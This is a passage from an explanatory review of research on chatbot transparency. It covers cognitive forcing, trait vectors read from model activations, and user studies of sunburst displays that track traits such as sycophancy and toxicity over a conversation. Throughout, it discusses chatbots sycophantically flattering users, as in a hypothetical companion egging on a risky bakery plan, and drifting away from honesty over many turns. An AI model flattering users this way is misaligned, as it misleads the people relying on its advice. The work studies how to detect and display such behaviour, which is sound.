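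The results for accuracy, meaning whether participants correctly recognised if a plan had an error, also contradict each other. In the raw data, Assumptions had the highest accuracy. In a regression that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, it had the lowest, at 33 percent, against 52 percent for the control group and 58 percent for WhatIf. Ghosh and colleagues describe the results as consistent. The most likely explanation is that the regression counted wrong judgements as correct, since it also shows faulty plans as easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the raw data. Even if so, the difference between Assumptions and the control group was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.33).

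In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and the plain button. Six preferred Assumptions, and several felt it had taught them something about the AI. One said that the assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks", which is the closest any of these participants came to describing a better understanding of the model itself. But GPT-4o had also written the suggested assumptions, along with one deliberately wrong option for each step. Participants could enter their own answer, but those who chose from the list were mostly reading the model's account of its own plan. Nobody tested whether they could then predict what it would do with a different request. Their feeling of insight is weak evidence that they could, given how little GPT-4's explanations helped Hong and Roth's volunteers.

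### Better decisions, untested predictions

These experiments measured decision quality, how often people followed wrong advice, and what people thought of the interface, but not whether forcing helps people predict the model. Forcing could improve all three without helping people understand the AI any better. For example, someone who has already chosen the rice can reject the AI's suggestion about the broccoli without knowing which meals the AI will get wrong next.

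The woman with the bakery plan could benefit in the same limited way. If the chat window made her write down how many months of rent she had saved before it showed the companion's opinion, she might make a more sensible decision about her job. But she would be no better at predicting when the companion would stop asking about money. If the step made her ignore its opinions entirely, she might pay even less attention to how they were changing.

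Forcing could still help with prediction if the forced step were itself a prediction. For example, she could guess the companion's reply before seeing it and then compare the two. Many studies of explanations ask participants to predict an AI's output, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this task may itself be a strong form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people attend to the AI in a way they otherwise wouldn't. If so, such studies overstate how well explanations work in ordinary use.

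Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess GPT-4's answer and give a reason every time, so in effect they worked under forcing throughout, and explanations still hardly helped them. Explanations may help even less when people chat without having to guess or give reasons. The effect of forcing on prediction is also hard to isolate, because everyone who takes such a test is forced to predict. Researchers would have to let some people chat with forced steps and others without, and ask both groups for predictions only afterwards.

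Repetition is a further problem in long conversations, because a step that makes someone think the first time may be a reflex by her fiftieth message. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly evaluated forcing as a short-term measure within a single session. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can sometimes worsen people's tendency to defer to machines, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue". Karny and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2025 to add forcing to a trait display, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues have since tested whether forcing during live chats helps people resist manipulation.

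## How traits are read from a model's activations and displayed

A trait display gives people new information from inside the model, which a forced step does not. Researchers proposed showing this information to ordinary users before anyone had tried it.

### Gauges for a chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots need instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They conjectured that a language model's network contains readable representations of parts of the world, and that two of these, its representations of the person it is talking to and of itself, would matter to almost every user.

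They give an example from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned wearing a dress. An English speaker would have seen no sign of the first guess, though it could have affected the advice.

Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested" and had run no user studies. They thought even unreliable readings would be worth showing, since people could see from a flickering gauge that the system is uncertain. They also suggested that the display should alert users when a normally unimportant reading shifts suddenly.

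*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and colleagues, describes TalkTuner, a dashboard for the first of the two representations. TalkTuner used probes, small classifiers that learn to recognise a property from a network's activations. It displayed the model's running estimates of four user attributes and let users change those estimates. In a study with 19 people, the estimates were right 78 percent of the time after six turns, and less often for women than for men. Participants found the chatbot more transparent, and the study suggests that the dashboard changed how they thought about AI. These findings concern participants' attitudes and don't show how well they could predict the chatbot.

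Researchers could check TalkTuner's estimates about participants against facts about them, an advantage that later displays lack. No comparable record exists of how sycophantic a chatbot is, so anyone who builds a gauge for sycophancy also has to find something to check it against.

### Building a trait vector

In 2025, Karny and colleagues built a display that showed the model's traits instead of the user's. Probes need a lot of labelled data, so the researchers used a method that needs less, from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. The paper identifies directions for seven traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in the activations of two open-weight models.

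A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network holds a list of several thousand numbers for it, called the token's activation. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A trait vector is an arrow in that space from where activations usually lie when the model shows the opposite of a trait to where they usually lie when it shows the trait.

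To build the arrow for empathy in their 2026 study, Karny and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five pairs of opposed system prompts. One pair contrasted instructions to show deep understanding and compassion with instructions to keep to the facts and dismiss the person's feelings as irrelevant. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost their job. The researchers put every question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, under each of the ten prompts, and recorded the activations at every layer for the resulting 400 replies.

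Models don't always do what a system prompt asks, so a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each reply from 0 to 100 for empathy. The researchers kept replies to the compassionate prompts if they scored at least 50 and replies to the detached prompts if they scored at most 50. They discarded refusals. Then they averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, averaged again over all the replies in each group, and subtracted:

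v = mean activation of empathetic replies − mean activation of unempathetic replies.

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction should mostly cancel the content they share, such as the lost job, and leave the difference in manner. The filter can make the groups' topics uneven if it removes more replies on certain topics from one group than from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which uses the same method to measure traits such as altruism, avoids this problem by keeping a pair of replies only when both pass the filter.

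In the first attempt at toxicity and sycophancy, Llama often refused to play the role it was given, which left fewer usable replies, and the judge misclassified some of the subtler ones. Karny and colleagues then generated five replies instead of one for each combination of prompt and question, and switched to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1. They report that these changes solved both problems.

A difference of averages also includes anything else that separates the two groups. Sycophantic replies are probably warmer than honest ones, so a vector labelled "sycophancy" may also reflect a good deal of warmth. There is some evidence of such overlap. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper that reviews this research, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note that Runjin Chen and colleagues' vectors shifted together when the models were trained further. In the bakery example, the companion's warmth and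 flattery may well rise together, and a display might not distinguish them.

### From an activation to a percentage

The trait score measures how far one activation reaches along the arrow:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

Here a is the activation of a single token, a · v is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add the results), and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0). The dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the squared length of v is 4, so the score is 6/4 = 1.5. This means that a extends 1.5 times the length of v in the direction of v. The second entry of a doesn't affect the score because the second entry of v is 0.

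Dividing by the arrow's squared length puts every trait on a comparable scale, where one unit is the distance along the arrow between the average reply that shows the trait and the average reply that shows its opposite.

Some traits still had a wider range of scores than others, so Karny and colleagues rescaled them. Claude wrote system prompts that pushed each trait to its extremes. The researchers ran simulated 12-turn conversations under each prompt, with the user's messages in ten random orders, and took the highest and lowest scores as the ends of the scale. A positive score is divided by the highest and a negative one by the lowest, and anything beyond the ends counts as 1. If the highest score for empathy is 3, a score of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and the display shows 50 percent empathetic. This means that the score is halfway to the most extreme reading in the simulations, not that half the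 replies are empathetic.

The two ends of the scale have separate divisors, so the same percentage can represent different distances from zero on each side. If the lowest score were −1, a raw score of −0.5 would appear as 50 percent unempathetic, although it is only a third as far from zero as 1.5, which appears as 50 percent empathetic.

A score of zero means that the activation has no component along v, not necessarily that the model is behaving neutrally. Suppose the empathetic replies in the example averaged (5, 1) and the unempathetic ones (3, 1). The difference would still be (2, 0), but the average unempathetic reply would score +1.5, and the chart would label it empathetic. Subtracting the midpoint between the two groups first would prevent this, but the formula doesn't do so. The real offsets may be much smaller than in this example. Still, a reading of "12 percent empathetic" is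 not firm evidence that the chatbot is on the empathetic side.

### Reading before the reply exists

Karny and colleagues take the reading at the last token of the user's message. By that point, attention has carried information from the system prompt and every earlier turn to the current position, and the model is about to start its reply. Averaging over the whole conversation would weight the earlier text differently from how the model uses it. Taking the reading at the last token also lets the chart start updating before the reply exists. In principle, the woman could see the sycophancy reading jump and guess what kind of answer was coming.

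Oddly, the vector comes from tokens the model wrote, while the score comes from a token the user wrote. Researchers could also build the vector from the last token of the prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how trait vectors affect the writing and grading of short answers, computes both versions, but its reported experiments use the version averaged over replies.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that the mismatch could matter. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues' work in which questions about Qwen 3 32B's experience gradually lead it to claim that it is conscious. They tracked the model's position along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates its default character from other roles. In one version, they held the activations near the default while the model wrote its replies, but not while it processed the user's messages.

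The readings on the replies differed sharply between this version and the normal one, but those on the user's messages were nearly identical. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that while the model processes a user's message, the axis represents the user rather than the character the model is playing. If trait vectors work the same way, a display that reads the user's last token could partly be showing the user's traits rather than the chatbot's.

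This result comes from one conversation, with a different model and a different direction, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. The last token may also differ from the rest of the message because the model's reply comes next. In a second test, Beckmann and Butlin altered the stored activations of the model's earlier replies and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "language model" every time with the change, and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it. So the model partly rebuilds its character from its own earlier replies, and the network could already be using those replies at the user's last token.

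The reading can't depend on the user's message alone, because the scores changed with the system prompt in Karny and colleagues' own checks. Even a reading that mostly reflected the message could be useful, because Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicts fairly well where the next reply will fall on the Assistant Axis.

### What the validation compared

To check the scores against chatbots with known trait levels, Karny and colleagues asked Claude to write system prompts that expressed each trait at a given level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. The 2026 study used 100 prompts per trait, ten at each of ten levels. The researchers combined each prompt with 20 questions, computed the trait scores, and fitted a straight line to predict the score from the requested level. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

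| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Traits | 8 | 6 |
| Test prompts per trait | 25, at five levels | 100, at ten levels |
| Layer used | 20 | 11 |
| Lowest R² | 0.34 (hallucination) | at least 0.90 |
| R² for sycophancy | about 0.56 | at least 0.90 |
| Highest R² | 0.90 | at least 0.90 |

The improvement is large, but too much changed between the studies to say what caused it. The second study used a larger model and dropped hallucination, the trait with the worst fit. Karny and colleagues also write that smaller models, including the Llama-3.2-3B they had used in 2025, conversed too inconsistently for reliable analysis.

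In that earlier study, shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspected that averaging over more tokens added noise, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the score comes from a single token. In 2026 they kept every test prompt to three sentences. This removes the problem from the test, but not for users who write only a short prompt such as "be warm and supportive".

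Several other choices probably inflated the 2026 result. Claude wrote both the prompts for building the vectors and the prompts for testing them, so the vectors may reflect phrasing that the two sets share. Half of the 20 test questions came from the set used to build the vectors. The researchers chose layer 11 because it gave the best average fit in this same test, and they rebuilt the toxicity and sycophancy vectors after those did poorly in validation. These choices aren't unusual, and I wouldn't expect a fit above 0.90 to disappear entirely on new prompts, but it is closer to a best case than to an estimate for prompts that users write themselves.

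Three raters, one of them an author, read 60 of the 600 system prompts Claude had written and judged how strongly each expressed its trait. Their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of 0.99 points on the 10-point scale, so Claude was fairly good at writing a prompt of a given strength.

But the raters read the instructions given to the chatbot, not its replies. The regression has the same limitation, because it compares the score with the level requested in the prompt. If the requested toxicity level is 9 and Llama politely refuses, the activations might still reflect the request, and the score would count as accurate even though the reply was harmless. A stronger test would compare the scores with people's ratings of the replies.

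### How far a message moves the score

A display that updates at every turn also needs scores that respond to the conversation. Karny and colleagues had Claude write user messages meant to bring out each of the 12 poles, two for each trait, and put them into simulated conversations in random order. They ran these conversations under the two system prompts from their user study, one for a helpful assistant and one for a bold, opinionated chatbot willing to role-play. The table gives the average change in the displayed score after a message aimed at each pole.

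| Pole the message aimed at | Assistant | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | +0.66 / −0.12 | +0.69 / −0.06 |
| Robotic / human-like | +0.46 / −0.45 | +0.60 / −0.40 |
| Sophisticated / simplistic | +0.39 / −0.22 | +0.34 / −0.24 |
| Romantic / platonic | +0.37 / −0.01 | +0.29 / −0.10 |
| Toxic / respectful | +0.24 / −0.28 | +0.26 / −0.27 |
| Sycophantic / honest | +0.06 / −0.23 | +0.14 / −0.14 |

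Every change is in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the scores respond to what users write. But the sizes vary a lot. A message that invited empathy from the assistant moved the empathy score by 0.66, while one that invited sycophancy moved the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

There are at least two possible explanations for that 0.06. Llama may have stayed honest despite the invitation to flatter, in which case the small change in the score was accurate. Or it may have flattered the simulated user without the score reflecting it. Karny and colleagues take the overall pattern as confirmation that the scores capture changes in the chatbot's behaviour, but the table contains only scores, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Sycophancy may also take more than one message to develop. That would fit the earlier finding that models gave way gradually over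 ten turns of rebuttals, but it would make the one-message test a poor guide to the trait that matters most in the bakery case.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Each trait vector comes from short exchanges, each with one system prompt, one question and one reply. The turn-by-turn display applies the same vector at the tenth or twentieth turn, which assumes that the vector's direction still means the same thing by then. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a direction's meaning changed.

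They worked mainly with the model Gemma 3 27B and a set of yes/no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and found a direction in its activations that separated the true answers from the false ones. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and added a couple of examples with reversed answers. The false answers now fell on the "true" side. The same reversal happened along a direction for ethics.

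The first direction may have tracked the answer expected of the model rather than the truth. To rule this out, the researchers found a new direction using both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it would work on both. They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the correct side, but answers about the conversation's subject flipped, so that the model represented the true ones as false. The same flip occurred when Gemma took part in a similar conversation instead of receiving a script. A science fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

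These directions represent truth and ethics, and the researchers found them with a different method, so the result doesn't show that the six trait vectors fail. The scale from sycophantic to honest seems the most vulnerable, since whether praise is honest depends partly on what the model represents as true. If an hour of enthusiasm led the companion's network to represent "this bakery will succeed" as a fact, its praise might register as honest. The sycophancy gauge would then look safest in the conversations that had gone most wrong. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

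Lu and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their Assistant Axis also comes from single exchanges yet tracked drift over many turns. Keeping the model's activations within the normal range along this axis made harmful and bizarre replies rarer without reducing the model's abilities. So at least one direction stays connected to behaviour well into a conversation. But the axis captures a broader contrast than any single trait and is averaged over the tokens of the model's replies, whereas Karny and colleagues' six vectors are narrower and use a single token from the user's message. Those vectors may track behaviour just as well over many turns, but the 12-turn simulations show only that the scores change.

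### What the user sees beside the chat

The main chart is a sunburst, a ring of wedges around a centre. Its inner ring has three coloured sectors: green for desirable traits such as empathetic and respectful, red for potentially harmful ones such as toxic, sycophantic and romantic, and grey for style traits such as robotic. Each wedge in the outer ring represents one pole of a trait and extends further as the score for that pole rises. Opposite poles mirror each other across the vertical axis. Since a score can't be positive and negative at once, at most six of the 12 wedges have any length at a time. Hovering over a wedge opens a box with a short definition, the percentage and the name of the opposite pole.

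Karny and colleagues chose this shape over a bar chart partly because people tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list. They also wanted the outline to give an overall impression of the chatbot, looking spiky if its traits are extreme and smoother if they are balanced. However, the colours imply a judgement about the traits, so a person who has deliberately set up a romantic companion will see the behaviour she asked for shown in red.

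The static display is this chart alone, computed once from the system prompt. In the turn-by-turn display of 2026, the sunburst starts the same but changes after each message the user sends. The drift panel below it shows the history of one trait at a time. Each turn adds a dot at the bottom, placed between the trait's two poles, and a line connects it to the previous dot. Steady drift appears as a slanting line and a sudden change as a jump to one side. Clicking a wedge shows that trait's history. Clicking an earlier dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the matching message, so the woman could see what she had written just before a change.

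People can easily miss even a large shift when the chat, sunburst and panel all change at once, so the interface adds drift cues. After each turn, it finds the trait whose score has changed most since the previous turn and switches the drift panel to that trait. A line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appears under the user's message, and the message, the new dot and the matching wedge pulse gently. In the researchers' example, a user writes "I have been feeling lonely recently" and sees the romantic score rise. She might learn that emotional disclosures can change how the chatbot treats her.

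This is close to what Viégas and Wattenberg had in mind, and it suits sudden changes much better than gradual ones. If the companion's sycophancy score rose by 0.05 every turn, it would get halfway from zero to the maximum in ten turns. But it would never trigger a cue if some other trait moved by more than 0.05 each time, and in the simulations a single message could move empathy by more than ten times that amount. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their cues compare only the two most recent turns, and they suggest describing longer trends as well. Without that, the woman would have to think to check sycophancy herself, and check it again whenever the next cue switched the panel to something else.

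## 2025: a trait display shown before the conversation

Karny and colleagues first tested a trait display in its simplest form, a chart computed once from the system prompt. They released the study in November 2025 and later published it in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on intelligent user interfaces. Participants wrote the instructions for their own companion. Half of them then saw the chart, which showed what the model's activations suggested about its character, before they started talking to it.

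### Eighty people with a companion each

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 American adults through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person chose an avatar and wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. The prompt had to be grammatical and at least 100 characters long, partly to keep the trait scores stable.

In a survey, participants then rated how well they could predict unintended behaviour from their prompt, and said whether they trusted the model, given that models can be sycophantic or honest. They also predicted eight traits, each on a scale from 0 to 10 between two opposites.

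The two groups' experiences differed only after this survey. The 42 people in the display group clicked a button marked "Check Persona" and saw the static display for their prompt, with a pop-up that explained how to read it. The other 38 saw a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could go back to edit the prompt at any time. An edit erased the conversation, and people in the display group also had to generate a new display. At the end, participants again rated their trust in the chatbot and their ability to predict it, and said whether they had created the character they wanted.

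Participants predicted the eight trait scores once, before anyone had seen a chart, and did not repeat the predictions in the closing survey. The study can therefore show how well people predict trait scores without help, but not whether the display made their predictions more accurate.

### Right order, wrong levels

Each of the eight scales has two poles, which gives 16 traits. The researchers dropped "toxic" because no participant's prompt produced a positive toxicity score. For each of the other 15 traits, they compared the 80 predictions with the 80 trait scores in two ways.

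The predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, and every correlation was significant at the .001 level. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, so predictions accounted for just under half of the variation in scores. Some of the other correlations may have been much weaker, because with 80 people a correlation of about 0.36 is enough to reach that level of significance.

But the average prediction differed significantly from the average score on 11 of the 15 traits. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive number means people expected more of the trait than the score showed.

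| Scale | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Honest: +1.06 | Sycophantic: −0.42 |
| Encouragement | Encouraging: +1.19 | Discouraging: −0.17 (not significant) |
| Hallucination | Factual: +0.98 | Hallucinatory: +0.18 (not significant) |
| Empathy | Empathetic: +0.74 | Unempathetic: +0.01 (not significant) |
| Humour | Funny: +1.04 | Serious: −1.82 |
| Formality | Casual: +1.06 | Formal: −0.35 |
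| Sociality | Social: +0.03 (not significant) | Antisocial: +0.23 |
| Toxicity | Respectful: −0.29 | Toxic: excluded |

(The values for "respectful" and "discouraging" follow from the reported t statistics, because the effect size printed for "respectful" doesn't match its own test.)

People can predict the order of scores correctly and still get the levels wrong. Suppose three prompts have honesty scores of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and their writers predict 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is perfect, because it depends only on where each value lies relative to the average of its own list, yet every prediction is 50 points too high. Comparing averages would reveal that error but can miss others. If half the writers had guessed 30 points too high and half 30 points too low, the averages would match even though everyone was wrong. Karny and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference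 on four traits to suggest accurate calibration, but individual predictions for those traits may still have been wrong.

Each participant predicted the traits of one prompt, so the correlation is across participants. Those who expected more empathy had generally written prompts with higher empathy scores. The correlation does not show whether one participant could rank several of her own prompts, which would be more useful to her when choosing between two versions.

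Karny and colleagues describe the errors as a "pronounced optimism bias", meaning that people expected too much of the desirable traits and too little of the undesirable ones. Honesty, encouragement and sycophancy fit this pattern well. But the largest error by far was on seriousness, which the researchers class as neutral, and two errors ran the opposite way, with people expecting their chatbots to be slightly less respectful and more antisocial than the scores indicated. Those two errors are small and would not remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, which would leave nine significant differences. The errors are also less independent than the count suggests, because "honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of one scale, so expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy is largely the same mistake counted twice.

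### How much of the error belongs to the scale

Karny and colleagues think the rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than participants intended, and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests. The midpoint between the two poles was 5, so participants had only five steps in each direction, and each step became 20 percentage points when the researchers converted the ratings to match the scores. Someone who expected a chatbot to be 8 percent honest had to choose between 0 and 20. The researchers recommend a separate scale from 0 to 10 for each pole.

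Coarse steps alone would push some ratings up and others down, so they explain a consistent error only if people also avoided the midpoint. I think a bigger problem is that the top of the scale meant different things for the ratings and the scores. On the chart, 100 percent stood for the most extreme score that purpose-written prompts had produced. Participants gave their ratings before they saw the chart, so a person who rated her companion 8 out of 10 for honesty probably meant that it would be very honest by everyday standards.

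Prompt length could have widened this gap. The prompts that set the ends of the scale were one to five sentences long, and shorter prompts gave more extreme scores. If a one-sentence prompt set the maximum for empathy, a participant who asked for just as much empathy in four sentences would have received a lower percentage, so her prediction would have looked too high.

This can't explain the underestimates, since people expected less sycophancy than the scores showed. A misplaced zero point could explain them. If the scores leaned towards "sycophantic" or "serious" for every prompt, people would appear to underestimate those traits whatever they wrote. The sycophancy score was also one of the weaker ones in the researchers' validation. People may well have underestimated how sycophantic their companions would be, but the study can't separate their errors from errors in the score.

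The correlations rest on fewer assumptions, because shifting a scale or stretching it evenly doesn't affect them. In an interview for MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn said that people "incorrectly predicted its personality on 11 of the 15 traits". That statement leaves out the correlations, which are more favourable to users. Both results concern trait scores, not the chatbot's actual replies.

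### What the display changed

The display had no detectable effect on how people designed their chatbots. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the display and 1.58 without it (p = .78). The chatbots' traits changed by similar amounts in both groups between the first prompt and the last. Chats were also similar in length, at 8.2 messages with the display and 9.1 without it.

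These comparisons relied on few revisions and small samples. Everyone wrote at least one prompt, so an average of about 1.6 means that more than a third of each group never revised theirs, and their first and last trait scores were identical. Editing a prompt also meant losing the chat while a ten-minute timer ran. Groups of this size have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

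People's confidence didn't differ detectably either. After the chat, both groups gave similar ratings of their ability to predict unintended behaviour in general (p = .53) and negative behaviour in particular (p = .44). Karny and colleagues write that they found no evidence that the display helped users better anticipate unintended behaviour, but these self-ratings were the only evidence they collected on the point. The ratings would have missed even a large improvement in prediction if users didn't notice it themselves.

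The groups differed significantly only in trust. After the chat, the display group's average trust rating was 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the group with definitions (p = .042, d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display significantly increased trust. However, the display group had also given somewhat higher trust ratings in the opening survey, before the groups had seen anything different. That earlier gap was not significant (p = .19), but it was about 0.29 standard deviations, based on the reported statistics, which is well over half the size of the later gap. The change in trust from the first survey to the last did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44).

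The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so comparing the final ratings is legitimate. But of the seven comparisons based on the closing questionnaire, only trust reached significance, and only barely, so I would treat the effect as a possibility to test in a larger study. Even if the effect is real, it isn't clearly a good one. The woman with the bakery plan might trust a flattering companion more because it came with a chart, whether or not she understood the chart. Karny and colleagues also ask whether more trust without better prediction is desirable.

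Participants rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. These ratings are better evidence that people would use such a display than that it works, since participants in Hase and Bansal's study couldn't tell which explanations helped them.

In the written comments, one participant with the display wrote that they had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and then received false information. The display is meant to give this kind of warning, but this is a single case, and the hallucination score was the least reliable of the eight. A participant without the display had asked for concise replies and got them at first, but the chatbot then went back to long ones. A static display could not have warned of that change, even with a gauge for length, because it would have shown only what the prompt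 suggested at the start.

### Why the researchers expected more, and what they proposed

The display didn't change how people designed their chatbots, though Karny and colleagues had expected it to. One of several reasons they offer is that the task was too easy. Most sensible prompts for an emotional-support chatbot produce an acceptable one, and participants in both groups were very satisfied with their characters (6.21 out of 7 with the display and 5.97 without). The researchers suggest harder tasks, in which people have to avoid a particular dangerous trait or fix a chatbot that already behaves badly.

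This is plausible for toxicity, which hardly arose, but less convincing for sycophancy. People had underestimated sycophancy by the researchers' own measure, so the chart should have given many of them an unwelcome surprise and a reason to edit. Perhaps they didn't notice the red wedge, didn't mind it, or didn't know which of their words to change. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and each would call for a different fix.

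Another explanation is that people needed more practice. People in the display group generated an average of 1.79 charts each, which gave them little chance to learn how wording affects the scores. Karny and colleagues propose following people as they create several chatbots over a longer period. They also suggest that the display may have improved something they didn't measure, such as the quality of people's understanding or their sense of control. They base this on a few selected written comments, which can't establish a difference between the groups. In those comments, people with the display seemed to treat surprises as lessons about their prompts, while people without it seemed to treat them as faults in the system.

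Their last explanation is that nothing made participants think about what the chart showed. They propose adding cognitive forcing functions, such as a small pop-up note reminding people to consider which language in their prompt had produced the scores. They also suggest highlighting the words that had the most influence. In his interview with MIT Media Lab, Pataranutaporn likewise said of the results that "transparency alone is not enough".

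A tooltip reminder would be a very mild form of forcing, because anyone can close it without reading it. Highlighting isn't forcing, but it might help more because it would show a worried user what to edit.

Karny and colleagues' participants had already gone through a stronger forced step. The opening survey made all of them commit to a prediction for each of the eight traits just before the display group saw the chart, much like Buçinca and colleagues' "update" design. But the procedure included no later step in which people compared their predictions with the chart. The interface could have plotted each person's predictions on the chart and had them explain the largest gap before they could keep or change the prompt.

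To find out whether this improved her predictions, the researchers would also have had to ask her for new ones, preferably about a prompt whose chart she had not seen. In their 2026 study, Karny and colleagues did collect trait ratings after people had seen the display, but they put the chart next to the rating form.

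## May 2026: a trait display updated at every turn

In their second study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared how people rated a chatbot's traits when they had a display with how others rated them without one. They also tested a display that changed as the conversation went on. They first released the results in May, in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, and later revised the paper under a new title.

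They expected updates to help because people form a mental model of a machine by acting on it and seeing how it responds, so the model can only be as accurate as the feedback they get. A chat window gives feedback only in words, from which a user can learn roughly what the chatbot does but not how its internal state is changing. A chart that changes after every message would supply some of the missing feedback. With such a chart, the woman with the bakery plan could have seen at once whether the honesty reading fell when she objected to the question about rent.

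### Two chats and three groups

The researchers recruited 246 American adults aged 18 to 76 through Prolific and paid each of them $7 for about 35 minutes. Each participant had two ten-minute chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first without a display. For the second chat, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to the static display and 80 to the turn-by-turn display.

In both chats, participants read the system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted freely, and then rated the traits again. In the second chat, people in both display groups also saw the chart beside the form when they gave their first ratings. People without a display saw a panel headed "Traits to Monitor", which defined the six traits.

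The researchers used the same two personas as in their simulated conversations. The assistant was formal and was instructed always to obey the user, while the role-play persona had no such instruction and would take on any character. Each participant chatted with one persona and then the other, and the researchers balanced the order. In the second chat, each combination of persona and display had between 40 and 45 participants.

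The first chat shows how well people judge a chatbot unaided. Karny and colleagues compared the three groups on the second chat, when everyone had had the same amount of practice. They did not measure each group's improvement from the first chat to the second, because people might improve through practice alone. Instead, they used the first chat to adjust for differences in how well individuals judge chatbots, which makes a real difference between groups easier to detect.

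Everyone had the names and definitions of the traits, so comparing the two display groups with the group without a display isolates the effect of seeing the scores. The display groups had also received a short lesson in reading the chart, but the lesson alone probably made little difference. They had it before the first chat, and the three groups' errors in that chat did not differ significantly (every p was above .20).

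The comparison between the turn-by-turn and static displays is harder to interpret. After every message, the turn-by-turn display updated the chart and drew attention to the largest change. It also added a panel with each trait's history. If people did better with this display, the study can't show which of these features helped. Any advantage could appear only in the ratings after the chat, because both groups saw the same chart beforehand.

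### Calibration error, and which score to match

Karny and colleagues divided each rating by 10, so that ratings and trait scores both ran from −1 to 1. They then calculated a calibration error for each person in each chat:

error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + e₄² + e₅² + e₆²) / 6],

where each e is the rating minus the trait score for one of the six traits.

Suppose the woman's ratings of the six traits are off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The squared errors add up to 2.36, their mean is about 0.39, and the square root of that is about 0.63. Her typical error is therefore about six points on the scale she used. The plain average of her errors is a little lower, at 0.57, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Someone who badly misjudges one trait gets a worse result than someone who slightly misjudges all six, even if their errors add up to the same total.

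The trait scores change during a chat, so the researchers also had to decide which score a rating should match. For ratings given before the chat, they used the initial score, which comes from the system prompt alone. They compared ratings given after the chat with the initial score, the score at the last turn, and the average over all turns.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the companion's honesty score starts at +0.4 and falls steadily to −0.6, on the sycophantic side. Its average is −0.1. If the woman rates the companion −1 out of 10, she is exactly right by the average but off by 0.5 by either of the other two. If she has noticed how the companion ended up and rates it −6, she is exactly right by the final score but off by 0.5 by the average.

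Karny and colleagues consider the average the best match for the task because they had asked people to rate each trait "now that you've observed the conversation", which they interpret as a request for an overall judgement. They use the initial and final scores to infer how people reached their ratings. A gain against the initial score would suggest that people had stuck to what the system prompt implied, while a gain against the final score would suggest that they had followed the chatbot's changes turn by turn.

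This reasoning is sensible, but the instruction mentioned neither an average nor the end of the chat, and some participants may have rated the chatbot as they last saw it. The researchers recommend pre-registering future replications, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. This study was not pre-registered, so the argument about the task is the only justification readers have for using the average. This matters because the turn-by-turn display outperformed the static one only when the average was the reference point.

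### How well people did unaided

The table gives the average calibration error in the first chat, when nobody had a display.

| Ratings and reference point | Assistant | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, against the initial score | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat, against the initial score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, against the average score | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat, against the final score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

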